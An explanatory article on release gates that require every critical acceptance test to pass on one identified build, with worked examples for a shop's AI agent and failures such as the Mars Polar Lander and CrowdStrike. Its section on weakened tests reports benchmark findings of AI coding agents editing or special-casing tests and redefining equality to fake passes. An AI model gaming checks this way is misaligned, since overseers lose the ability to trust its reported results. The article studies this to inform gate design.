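# Release gates that require every critical acceptance test to pass on one candidate build

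## What are a release gate, a critical test and a candidate build?

A release gate is a rule that decides whether a version of a product may go out to its users. Most software companies have one, even if it is only a habit of holding back versions that fail their tests. In an unusually strict kind of gate, the people responsible for the product first agree on a list of critical tests, each important enough that a single failure blocks the release. A version may ship only if that exact version has passed every test on the list.

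Few people would object to this ideal, but it is hard to meet because tests take time to run and the product keeps changing in the meantime. The version a team tested on Monday may differ from the one it wants to ship on Friday. The meaning of "that exact version" is clearest if one follows a product from the programmer's desk to the user.

### From source code to release

Programmers write source code, which is text. A build process translates the code into machine instructions, adds libraries that other people wrote, and bundles everything into files a computer can run. SLSA's *Terminology*, the glossary of a framework for protecting software from tampering, calls such a bundle an "artifact", which it defines as an immutable blob of data. To release the product, the company publishes the artifact under a name that users' machines can use to fetch it.

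Engineers use "build" for both the process of building and its result. SLSA reserves it for the process. For a release gate, a build means the result, one fixed, identifiable version of the product, as in "the bug is in Tuesday's build." Any change to its contents makes a new build. The candidate build is the one that a team proposes to release and puts through the gate.

The same source code does not always give the same build. *The Deployment Pipeline* (Farley, 2007), an early account of automated releases, explains that a team that stores only its source code has to recompile it before each round of testing, and may pick up a different compiler or library version without noticing. Farley recommends compiling once, keeping the resulting files and moving them through every later stage. Tannenbaum's *Continuous Integration*, which describes practice at Google, gives the same advice and counts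 the product's fixed settings as part of the candidate, since configuration mistakes cause a large share of the bugs that reach users. Google's *Release Engineering* describes build tools that depend only on known versions of compilers and libraries, so two people who build the same revision on different machines should get identical results.

### How a digest identifies a build

Version names make poor identifiers because people can move them from one build to another. Docker's *Image digests* warns that the tags on images (bundles of packaged software) can be reused or changed. Google's package labels work similarly, and applying a label such as "canary" (a build that goes to a small part of production first) to a new package moves the label there. A note that "latest" passed the refund test is therefore of little use a week later, when "latest" may point to different files.

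A release gate uses a cryptographic digest to detect whether a build has changed since someone computed its digest. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015) gives the same purpose for digests of messages. A hash function computes the digest, a short value of fixed length, from the contents of a file of any length. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest. The US standards agency NIST expects any change to the input to give a different digest "with a very high probability", and considers it computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same digest. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible digests, roughly 10^77, so accidental matches are not a practical worry.

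The team computes the digest as soon as the build finishes and records it with every test result. Just before release, it computes the digest of the files about to ship and compares the two. A mismatch means that the team tested one build and is about to ship another. It doesn't show how the builds differ or whether the difference matters, since correcting a spelling mistake changes the digest just as much as a new refund policy does. Teams can also identify a build by its digest instead of a name. In the image format that OCI, an industry standards body, maintains, the digest is the content's identifier, so a machine can request exactly the files that the team tested.

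### Acceptance tests, verdicts and the gate

Most software tests check parts of a product. A component test, for example, might check that one function adds up an invoice correctly. An acceptance test checks whether the whole product does what its users or regulators require. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus from an international body that certifies software testers, places acceptance testing at the point where a team must show that the product is ready to deploy, and recommends that the intended users do the testing where possible. Farley explains that smaller tests can't show this readiness because they are closely tied to the code. In bad cases, they prove only that the programmers built what they had in mind, which may not be what the business needed.

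A test's verdict is its recorded outcome, which can be pass, fail, inconclusive, error or not run. A useful record includes at least the test, the build (identified by its digest) and the verdict. The test needs its own identifier because people edit tests as well as products. ISTQB therefore treats test cases, scripts and results as items to put under version control alongside the software.

The release gate turns these records into a decision, and its criteria need not be strict. ISTQB lists typical criteria for ending a round of testing, among them a level of coverage, a count of failed tests, or a plain yes-or-no condition. It even accepts running out of time or money, provided that the stakeholders have reviewed and accepted the risk of going live. A pass-all gate allows a release only if every required test passes. Farley describes a deployment system with such a gate, which would install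 only candidates that had passed all acceptance tests. Deploying a failed candidate was practically impossible without a lot of manual work, which Farley thought was good for discipline. Some teams at Google go further and deploy every build that passes all its tests, while others make a new build each hour and choose among them by test results and features.

### How a test comes to be critical

If a single failure blocks the release, the list of critical tests has to be short and well chosen. The choice naturally starts from the harm a failure would cause, and a good question to ask of each test is whether anyone responsible would ship the product knowing that it fails. This is a better basis for the list than the level of risk, which ISTQB defines by likelihood and impact and, in the quantitative version, calculates by multiplying the two. The level of risk is a good guide to where testers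 should spend their hours but a less reliable guide to what should block a release. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a wrong delivery date in one conversation out of 50, at a cost of $5 each time, and reveals a customer's address to a stranger in one out of a million, at a cost the shop puts at $50,000. The expected losses are 10 cents and 5 cents per conversation, so the wrong dates are the bigger risk. Yet most shops would release a chatbot with a known fault in its delivery dates and would not release one that they had watched give away an address.

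The next step is to turn the harm into a scenario with a pass condition. A common format has three parts: Given (the starting situation), When (the event) and Then (the result that must follow). The "Then" has to be definite enough that two people reading the same transcript would reach the same verdict. Anthropic's developer guide *Define success criteria and build evaluations* contrasts a bad criterion, that a model "should classify sentiments well", with a better one that sets a minimum accuracy score on 10,000 held-out posts, a 99.5% rate of non-toxic outputs and a limit on response time. Anthropic also observed in a January 2026 engineering article that writing evaluations early forces a product team to specify what success means.

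In an invented example, an online shop wants an AI agent to answer its customers. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds and file requests with other departments. The shop's staff consider what could go badly wrong and choose four critical scenarios.

| Scenario | Given | When | Then (the pass condition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | The agent may refund up to $200 on its own authority | A customer insists on a $350 refund | The agent refunds no more than $200 and refers the rest to a member of staff |
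| Identity check | The customer has not yet confirmed their identity | The customer asks for the address on the account | The agent withholds the address and starts the identity check |
| Emergency message | A customer is asking about a heater they bought | The customer writes that it has caught fire and someone is hurt | The agent's first reply tells the customer to call the emergency services |
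| Data deletion | A customer has confirmed their identity | The customer asks the shop to delete their personal data | The agent files a deletion request for that account and no other |

An AI agent may answer the same message differently each time, so a real pass condition would also specify the number of attempts. The example uses one attempt per scenario for simplicity.

The shop should fix this list before anyone sees a result. If the emergency scenario fails the day before a planned launch, somebody will point out that customers rarely report fires to a chatbot, or that the wording of the test was odd. Those objections might be right, but the person raising them now has a reason to want them to be right, and ISTQB notes that confirmation bias makes unwelcome test results hard to accept. Its syllabus describes an approach in which customers, developers and testers write the acceptance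 tests together before the programmers write the feature. Microsoft's *Stabilize a Release Candidate* (2008) similarly advises teams close to a launch to identify the success criteria first, and to settle which scenarios are most critical and who determines whether a test passes. If a critical test later turns out to be faulty, the team can correct it openly and run it again.

### What counts as a build of an AI product

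For ordinary software, the build is the compiled files and their settings. It is tempting to think that for an AI product the build is the model, meaning its weights, the numbers that training produces and that the product then uses to compute every answer. But users never meet the weights alone. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, trace the other pieces that stand between the weights and the user, and several of them bear directly on the shop's agent:

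- The system prompt is the standing text of instructions that the model receives with each conversation. The $200 limit probably lives there.
- Safety filters check what goes in and what comes out, and may block or rewrite an answer, so the behaviour that users see can differ substantially from that of the model on its own.
- Tool definitions set out which actions the model can request and in what form, such as looking up an order or paying a refund.
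- Sampling settings control how the system picks each next word. One of them, temperature, sets how much randomness goes into the choice.
- The inference software runs the model on the company's hardware. Engineers often store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change answers even though the model keeps its name.

Changing any of these can change behaviour, so any such change makes a new build. In spring 2026, after weeks of complaints that the work of its programming assistant, Claude Code, was getting worse, Anthropic published a post-mortem that traced the complaints to three changes. One was an instruction to be less wordy, added to the system prompt on April 16. Together with other prompt changes, it hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Another was a change to the default amount of reasoning, and the third was a bug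 that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Willison (2026) noted that the models themselves were not to blame. Anthropic's tests and staff had missed all three faults, partly, InfoQ (2026) reported, because the staff were using different builds from the public.

So the digest of an AI product has to cover the whole assembly. One way to do this is to list every component, with its own digest or exact setting, in a file called a manifest, and then compute the manifest's digest. Changing any component changes the manifest and therefore its digest. Cesarano and Monperrus call for something like this, which they call a "lockfile" after the files that pin the exact libraries a conventional program uses, and they find that AI systems generally lack one.

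Two difficulties remain even with a manifest. First, a programmer who loses a compiled file can often rebuild it from source, but two training runs with the same procedure give different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a digest of the weights therefore authenticates the file but can't be used to tell how anyone produced it. For a release gate, this means keeping the weights file and treating any retrained model as a new build. The second difficulty is harder. If the shop rents its model from another company over the internet, it never holds the weights and can't compute their digest. It can pin its own prompt, filters and tools, but for the model it has to trust a version name, and the provider may change which model that name refers to.

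The shop in the example holds its own copy of the weights, so it can identify each build completely. Its team produces three builds in succession:

| Component | Build A | Build B | Build C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | version 1 | version 1 | version 1 |
| System prompt | version 1 | version 2 | version 2 |
| Safety filter | version 1 | version 1 | version 2 |
| Tool definitions | version 1 | version 1 | version 2 |
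| Sampling settings and inference software | version 1 | version 1 | version 1 |

Someone who tracked only the model's name would see one product here, where the gate has to deal with three. (Frontier developers sometimes release the same weights with different safeguards, which raises the same issue on a larger scale.)

### The rule

A candidate build may ship only if the team has run every critical test on that build and all of them passed. In symbols, let *T* be the agreed list of critical tests, *b* the candidate build, and *v*(*t*, *b*) the verdict of test *t* on build *b*. The gate opens for *b* exactly when *v*(*t*, *b*) = pass for every *t* in *T*.

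The gate has three requirements, and a team can meet any two while breaking the third. First, every critical test must have run. If the shop's team runs only the refund, identity and emergency scenarios on build C, it has no verdict on data deletion, even if all three pass. Second, every test must pass. Results are not averaged, so one failure in four keeps the gate shut, however well the agent does the other three tasks. Third, all the verdicts must belong to the build that ships. If the shop releases C, it needs four passes recorded against the digest of C.

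## Why do passes on different builds not add up?

The shop's team tests each build and uses the results to make the next one. On build A, the agent refunds the full $350, because the system prompt mentions the $200 limit only once, in the middle of a long paragraph. It also asks the customer with the burning heater for an order number before it mentions the emergency services. The team rewrites the prompt for build B, which fixes both faults. But the new prompt also tells the agent to settle account questions itself wherever it can, and the agent now reads out an address to someone who hasn't confirmed their identity. For build C, the team tightens the safety filter and changes the tools to give the agent a reference number in place of each address. The team reruns the three scenarios that failed on an earlier build, and all three pass. Nobody reruns data deletion, which passed on both earlier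 builds.

| Scenario | Build A | Build B | Build C | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | fail | pass | pass | pass (from C) |
| Identity check | pass | fail | pass | pass (from C) |
| Emergency message | fail | pass | pass | pass (from C) |
| Data deletion | pass | pass | not run | pass (from B) |

Every test in the table has passed on at least one build, but no build has passed all four. Many teams watch a dashboard like the right-hand column, with one light per test that changes only when somebody reruns that test. All four lights are green. Then someone runs data deletion on build C, and it fails because two accounts at the same address now share a reference number, so the agent files a deletion request for both. The shop can't release any of its three builds.

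The green dashboard combined the refund handling of build C with the deletion handling of build B, but no build had both. In the notation of the previous section, the dashboard supports at most the claim that every test passes on some build (∀*t* ∃*b* *v*(*t*, *b*) = pass), while a release needs one build that passes every test (∃*b* ∀*t* *v*(*t*, *b*) = pass). The first claim is much weaker because it allows a different build for each test. Similarly, if at least one of a town's three pharmacies opens each day, it doesn't follow that any of them opens seven days a week.

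### How wide the gap can be

Suppose the list has ten scenarios and each passes independently on any given build with probability 0.9. A build passes all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. Now suppose the team makes three such builds and ticks off a scenario as soon as any of them passes it. A scenario stays unticked only if it fails on all three builds, which has probability 0.1^3 = 0.001. The team therefore completes the list with probability 0.999^10, or about 99%, even though the build it is about to ship has only about a 35% chance of passing everything.

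One of the other two builds might be clean, of course. The chance that at least one of the three passes everything is 1 − (1 − 0.35)^3, or about 72%. That leaves about 27% of cases in which the checklist is complete and no releasable build exists. Longer lists make this worse:

| Event | 10 scenarios | 30 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| A given build passes every scenario | 35% | 4% |
| At least one of three builds passes every scenario | 72% | 12% |
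| Every scenario passes on at least one of three builds | 99% | 97% |

These figures assume that the result of one scenario is independent of the other scenarios on the same build and of the same scenario on other builds. Real products break this assumption in both directions. If some builds are good and others bad, so that all ten scenarios pass or fail together, a build passes everything 90% of the time and the problem mostly disappears.

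Trade-offs between scenarios make a clean build less likely. A filter strict enough to catch every leaked address may also block replies that customers need, and loosening it brings the leaks back. In the extreme case, no two scenarios ever fail on the same build, so the ten 10% failure chances add up to 100% and every build fails exactly one scenario. If the failing scenario varies at random from build to build, three builds still pass every scenario at least once between them 99% of the time, but no build passes all ten. Each scenario has the same 90% pass rate in all these situations, while the chance of a clean build ranges from 90% down to zero. A team therefore can't work out that chance from the separate pass rates and has to run the whole list on one build.

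### Why a fix in one place breaks something in another

Trade-offs are common because the parts of a product share things, which in conventional software means code. When Firefox's developers restored a missing scrollbar on the browser's Settings page, the page's search box began to shift whenever a search found nothing. *RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026) uses this case to show how hard it is to guess which other scenarios a fix will affect. Security patches can also cause new problems. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes a patch for the vulnerability CVE-2018-7191 whose check on device names rejected most valid names. This created a new way to knock the system out of service, and the developers needed another patch to repair the first.

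Parts of a program also share resources such as memory and processor time, so a fix that makes one step slower can make another step miss its deadline. An AI agent's tasks also share a system prompt, so a sentence written for refunds is still present when a customer reports a fire. For example, Anthropic's instruction to be less wordy hurt Claude Code's programming.

A neural network has no separate part that handles refunds, so further training that corrects one answer also adjusts weights that other answers depend on. A programmer who changes a function can look up which other functions call it, but nobody can look up which answers depend on a given weight.

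### How often fixes are faulty

Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), sampled post-release fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were themselves incorrect and had affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when simultaneous operations interfere with one another, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the files in question made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

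That study is 15 years old, but newer studies also found that changes introduce bugs. Su and colleagues traced 97,347 changes merged into Firefox between May 2019 and January 2025, and found that 11,910 of them (12.2%) introduced new bugs, despite automated tests and code review before each merge. They consider this a low estimate, because some bugs go unnoticed and others never get linked to the change that caused them. The rate can't be compared with the 2011 range to show a trend, because it covers new features as well as fixes. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) cites a study of 5,741 Linux kernel bug reports in which about half of the bugs were regressions, meaning that something that used to work had stopped working.

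Running every critical test on the candidate build protects only the scenarios those tests cover. Su and colleagues found that many of these Firefox bugs appear only after unusual sequences of actions, so rerunning the existing tests would not reliably have caught them.

AI now writes a large share of new code, and it also breaks code that worked. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. Ten coding agents worked through the chains, each building on its own earlier code, while hidden tests checked the result after every request. The agents completed 95% of requests given in isolation. But in 23% to 43% of attempts at the chains, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while handling a later request, usually a test of its own earlier work. Claude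 Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, had the lowest rate.

On average, 51% of attempts ended with every test passing, but only 39% got there without a missed request or a broken test along the way. The agents failed 3% to 6% of requests at each step, and Cuadron and Gupta found that compounding those rates over 20 requests, as in the earlier multiplication, roughly reproduces the 39% figure (0.95^20 is about 36%). The agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the failing tests.

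Two smaller studies found that coding agents' patches break existing tests, but at different rates, partly because the studies counted different things. *TensorBench* (2026), which sets agents tasks in a framework for numerical computing, counted patches that broke at least one existing test. Claude 4.7 did so in 16.1% of its patches, against 27.1% for its predecessor. OpenAI's Codex 5.4 did so in 36.7%, worse than both the version before it (28.1%) and the version after it (23.6%), although the share of tasks solved rose with every version. *TDAD* (2026) counted individual tests and found that an agent's patches for real bug reports broke 6.08% of the tests that had passed beforehand. Three of those patches broke every such test. Giving the agent a map of which tests depend on which code cut the rate to 1.82%, though the agent then more often produced no patch.

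### Negative flips

When an update changes the model itself, researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model loses:

NFR = Pr[new model wrong | old model right]

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured this rate for five updates within families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Both versions answered each question once, with randomness switched off. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 picked the correct option, the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 picked the howler monkey.

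The five updates and six benchmarks make 30 comparisons. Average accuracy rose in 29 of them, but in all 30 the new model got some questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. These losses ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +35.6 points | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |
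| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | HumanEval (programming) | +18.3 points | 17 of 67 (25.4%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +8.2 points | 274 of 999 (27.4%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

The high rates somewhat overstate the risk for critical tests. The models are small, and the old versions were often wrong on the harder benchmarks, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky and might not be repeated. Mistral v0.2, for example, solved only 449 problems in a set of 5,000. The old build normally passes a critical test comfortably, so the 2.6% in the top row is a better guide. Even at that rate, if the old model passed ten critical tests, the new one has about a 23% chance of failing at least one, again assuming independence.

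Sheng and Lu tested several ways to predict which answers are at risk in an update, such as the old model's confidence in its answer and the size of the shift between the two versions' outputs, but none worked across all tasks and updates. Low confidence in the old model was a fairly good predictor for multiple-choice questions but a weak one for harder mathematics and code. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that flips in image classifiers can also affect images the old model classified with high confidence, and that they are most likely when developers extend a classifier to new categories.

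### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander in January 1999. It reached Mars on December 3, began its descent, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, set up a review board and reported its findings in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board couldn't rule out other causes, but it had little doubt that the probable cause was the software shutting down the engines too early.

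Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signaled contact with the ground. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 meters, and the jolt could produce a false contact signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row from one leg as a landing. It correctly waited until the lander had descended to 40 meters before acting on a landing signal, but it stored the false signal from the unfolding legs and never cleared it. At 40 meters, that stored signal would have caused the software to cut the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second (50 miles per hour). For the next lander, engineers fixed the fault by adding one line of code.

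As a precaution, the engineers had the software start reading the sensors long before it needed them, because sudden jumps in the processor's workload had caused problems on other missions.

The project had a chance to catch the fault on June 4, 1998, when engineers unfolded the legs of the actual spacecraft with the touchdown software running. But an error in a wiring drawing had led technicians to connect the sensors wrongly, so no signal, false or real, reached the software. When the technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, the software detected nothing. The team traced this to the wiring, corrected it, and repeated the footpad test, in which the sensors now registered a landing, but nobody repeated the test in which the legs unfolded.

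For a release gate, the miswired lander and the rewired lander would be two different builds. The unfolding test had shown no problem on the miswired lander and the footpad test had passed on the rewired one, but no single configuration had a valid result for both. JPL claims only that a rerun "might have detected" the fault, though this seems likely because most of the leg tests on the flight hardware and on an engineering copy produced false signals long enough to trigger a shutdown. The board's lesson was that a team must rerun an important test after correcting a faulty set-up, and after changing any hardware or software involved in it. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) gives the same advice but allows an exception when there is a clear rationale for not rerunning.

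### Would a good team notice the gap anyway?

With only four scenarios and three builds, an attentive tester would probably spot the gap in the shop's table, and many teams rely on that kind of attention. But the table grows with every test and every build, and people tend to look hardest at whatever failed last.

Skilled people checked the Mars Polar Lander and still missed a software fault that let a false touchdown signal shut down its engines. A test in June 1997 had shown the false signal, but engineers didn't take it into account when they reviewed the touchdown code line by line two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't at the review. In the autumn of 1999, after NASA lost the lander's sister craft, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that could go wrong during the landing. They listed this failure but dropped their concern after hearing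 how the contractor had designed and tested the software. Engineers found the fault by accident, only after the lander was lost, when someone testing the next lander pressed the "touchdown" button too early, let go, and saw the engines shut down later anyway.

The project was short of money and staff, and many of its people worked 60-hour weeks. It is still relevant to release gates because most teams are under pressure in the last days before a release, when a gate has to work.

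Teams that build AI products may also be relying on the wrong tests. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined a coding agent whose developers maintained more than 300 automated tests. Noticeably worse versions still reached users because the tests checked whether the software ran correctly, and none measured how well the agent did its job. Using AI to check the work doesn't yet solve this either. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time.

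A rule helps because nobody has to suspect that a new filter might affect deletion requests. A person or script only has to check that each critical test has a pass recorded against the candidate's digest. Code-hosting services already automate a version of this. On GitHub, a required check must pass on the latest saved version of the code, and passes from earlier versions don't count (GitHub, *Troubleshooting required status checks*). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) goes further and ties each verdict to the version of the product, the version of the test and the environment in which the test ran. Such a record in June 1998 would have listed the unfolding test under the miswired lander and shown no result for the rewired one.

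## How do skipped, untested and repeated tests hide failures?

Recording each test result against the candidate's digest helps only if the results are true. On the shop's dashboard, an old pass from build B hid the fact that the data deletion test had no result on build C. Clearing old results would have exposed the gap. But some test systems automatically record missing results as passes, and people under pressure find other ways to make every test appear to pass.

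### A skipped job that reports success

GitHub's required checks ignore passes from earlier versions of the code, but they can still let a change through when tests never ran. Each batch of tests is a "job", and a project's owners can require certain jobs to succeed before a change joins the main code. However, according to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and doesn't block the change, even if the job is required.

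The effect depends on why the tests didn't run. GitHub lists three causes:

| Why the tests didn't run | What GitHub records | Can the change go in? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter on file paths, branches or commit messages skipped the whole workflow (a set of jobs) | Pending | No |
| A condition attached to the job was false | Success | Yes |
| The job depends on an earlier job, which failed | Skipped, which counts as a success | Possibly |

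The last row is the most worrying. Suppose the shop has one job that assembles the agent and another that runs the four critical scenarios, and only the scenarios are a required check. If the assembly breaks, GitHub skips the scenarios, and the required check may no longer block anything. GitHub's remedy is a setting that makes the dependent job run whatever happened earlier, so that it can fail. These rules govern merging code rather than releasing it, but they also affect releases if a team ships whatever is in its main branch.

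CircleCI, a company whose service runs tests and sends the results to GitHub, nearly adopted the same behaviour. CircleCI's *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* announced the change for April 28, 2025, to match GitHub's definition of a skip. It would also have reported success for jobs that never started for reasons unrelated to whether the product works: an earlier job had failed, a higher-priority group of jobs was already running, or the job asked for too many parallel machines.

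CircleCI postponed the change after feedback from users and then dropped it. According to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, the company decided not to report skipped jobs, so that nobody could bypass a required check by skipping it. GitHub keeps waiting for a required check that is never reported, and the code can't be merged. CircleCI expected to finish the switch by the end of June 2025. Customers on its older GitHub connection already had this behaviour.

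### A test that never started

A test may also produce no result because something it depends on is broken. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate for a system that looks for faults in sensor data. On one run the gate reported a pass after 48 seconds, although it had run only six of its eight consistency checks and neither of its two false-alarm checks. Nobody had initialized one of the databases in the test environment, so every check that read it raised an error, and the software marked those checks "unavailable".

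The gate then ignored the unavailable checks, counted failures among the checks that had produced a result, and passed the build if there were none. No false alarm check had produced a result, so the statement "every check in the set passed" was vacuously true for false alarms. Builds kept passing for about two weeks. The only outward sign was the short running time, which looked like an improvement.

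The gate had checked only the tests that finished, instead of the full list *T*. Jeon fixed it by comparing the number of checks that ran with the number the definitions required, and by adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", which fails the build. The next build failed with the same six-out-of-eight result that had been passing for two weeks. Jeon anonymized the system, so outsiders can't inspect it, but the mistake is easy to reproduce in a few lines of code.

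The same thing happens when a test suite selects no cases. If the shop's team relabels its four scenarios from "critical" to "release-critical" but the release script still runs everything labeled "critical", the script finds nothing to run and reports no failures. Jeon made a mistake of this kind in a tool that searched files for confidential terms. The tool reported a pass when the only file to check was of a type it skipped. Jeon had read the code several times without noticing the fault, because it was a missing comparison, not an incorrect line. The remedy is to test the gate with an input for which nothing runs and confirm that it blocks the release.

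There is little evidence on how common silent failures are. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) cites a study of 142,387 jobs in 81 industrial projects, in which developers reran 11% of the jobs that had reported success. Developers also rerun successful jobs for other reasons, so the figure is a better measure of how often they doubt a reported success than of how often jobs fail silently.

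Even a complete count doesn't show how good the checks are. After Jeon's repair, the gate still didn't require a fault detector to detect anything. Jeon later found a detector that was triggering by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. The build would still have passed if that detector had stopped triggering.

### A scenario nobody wrote

A gate can detect that a listed test is missing, but not that the list omits a case nobody thought of. In the shop's refund scenario, a customer asks for $350 at once. No scenario covers a customer who asks for $180 and, ten messages later, for another $180 on the same order, so an agent that pays both refunds could still pass all four tests.

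CrowdStrike's update of July 2024 is a costly example. The company sells security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. It keeps the software up to date by sending out small files of detection rules, which the installed program interprets. In February 2024 it added a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that supplied data to these rules provided only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch got through:

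- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases. All of them had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the program never had to read the 21st value.
- The stress test used a rule that matched any possible value, and it passed too.
- The tool that validated new rule files assumed that the program would receive all 21 values.
- The first rules that went out to customers also had a wildcard in the 21st field, and they worked.

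On July 19 the company sent out a rule that did specify the 21st field. The program tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows installations to be back online.

Before the incident, CrowdStrike tested a new type of rule in the program when it created the type, but it didn't do so for every later rule. It now tests every new rule this way, tests each field of every rule type with something other than a wildcard, and sends new rules to successive groups of customers instead of to everyone at once. A simpler test would probably have been enough to catch the fault, such as loading the new file onto an ordinary Windows computer and checking whether it kept running. The crash came with the next relevant message between programs, so it would have shown up quickly.

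CrowdStrike puts each new version of its program through Windows certification with the rule files that are current at the time. Rules written afterwards also count as part of the build, but they reach customers' machines without having been certified in combination with the program.

Boeing had not run a test that joined its other tests together before its Starliner capsule launched without a crew toward the International Space Station on December 20, 2019. The capsule was supposed to take the mission time from its Atlas 5 rocket during the final countdown, but it took it hours too early. After separation, its software registered the engine firing needed to reach a stable orbit as already done and skipped it. Ground controllers commanded the firing by hand, but the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station, and it landed two days later.

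Boeing's program manager, John Mulholland, explained in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* that the company had tested the flight software in "chunks", one for each part of the mission. The joint simulation with the rocket's maker stopped when the capsule separated. The engine firing was due about half an hour after liftoff, so the simulation would have exposed the error if it had run for some minutes longer. Boeing's engineers split the tests because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours and they hadn't recognized how much depended on the clock. Mulholland denied that they had taken shortcuts.

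After the clock error, engineers searched the rest of the software and found a second fault while the capsule was still in orbit. When the service module (the section with the main engines) separated before re-entry, it might have hit the crew's capsule, because the module's controller had the wrong map of its thrusters. Boeing had tested that software with an emulator because the real controller was in New Mexico for engine tests. The emulator didn't have the right map either, so the test passed. By the time of the flight, the real controller was back in the laboratory, where engineers reproduced the problem and sent up a fix. A release gate should not count a pass on a stand-in as a pass on the real hardware.

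A joint review by NASA and Boeing identified 61 corrective actions for the two software errors, and the final list for all the problems had 80 recommendations. The most notable, according to Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems*, was an end-to-end test before each flight with as much of the real flight hardware as possible. NASA and Boeing introduced these tests for the next flight, in 2022, and repeated them before the first flight with a crew.

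### Weakened and deleted tests

When a test keeps failing, the easiest way to get a pass is to change the test, which is right if the test itself is wrong. In *Understanding Flaky Tests*, Eck, Palomba and colleagues (2019) asked 21 Mozilla developers about 200 unreliable tests they had dealt with. Some of the tests failed because they accepted too narrow a range of values. Developers usually corrected the range, but they switched off 16% of these tests. Eck and colleagues suspect that the developers were short of time and preferred a test suite with no failures. Switching off a failing test leaves the behaviour it checked untested and raises the share of tests that pass.

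AI coding agents do this too. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured it in *ImpossibleBench* by taking programming problems from two existing benchmarks and altering the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass had to be a cheat. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while the test passes only if the function returns "false" for 7. An agent could pass by adding a line that handles 7 as a special case.

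OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real, multi-file software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of small, self-contained puzzles with one wrong value. Anthropic's Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which they had been told not to do. OpenAI's models also used subtler methods, such as redefining equality so that every comparison succeeds.

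These rates probably overstate what happens in ordinary work, where an agent can usually pass the tests honestly. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for today's agents either. The comparisons between set-ups are more useful for a team designing a release gate:

- *Instructions.* On contradictory puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt. The rate fell to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test.
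- *A way out.* On the contradictory software projects, an option to flag the task for a human cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
- *Access.* Read-only tests stopped agents from editing them but not from writing code that recognized them. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, honest tasks.

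AI monitors that looked for cheating afterwards caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the software projects. It therefore seems safer to keep the critical tests where the programmer, human or AI, can't edit them, and to have the gate reject a pass on any version of a test other than the agreed one. Code could still be written to recognize the tests, so the team should keep some variations of each scenario private until the candidate is ready.

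### Rerunning a test until it passes

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same build. The usual response is to run it again. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system that tests Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, reruns a failed test up to five times. If any attempt succeeds, the system labels the test "flaky" and lets the build through.

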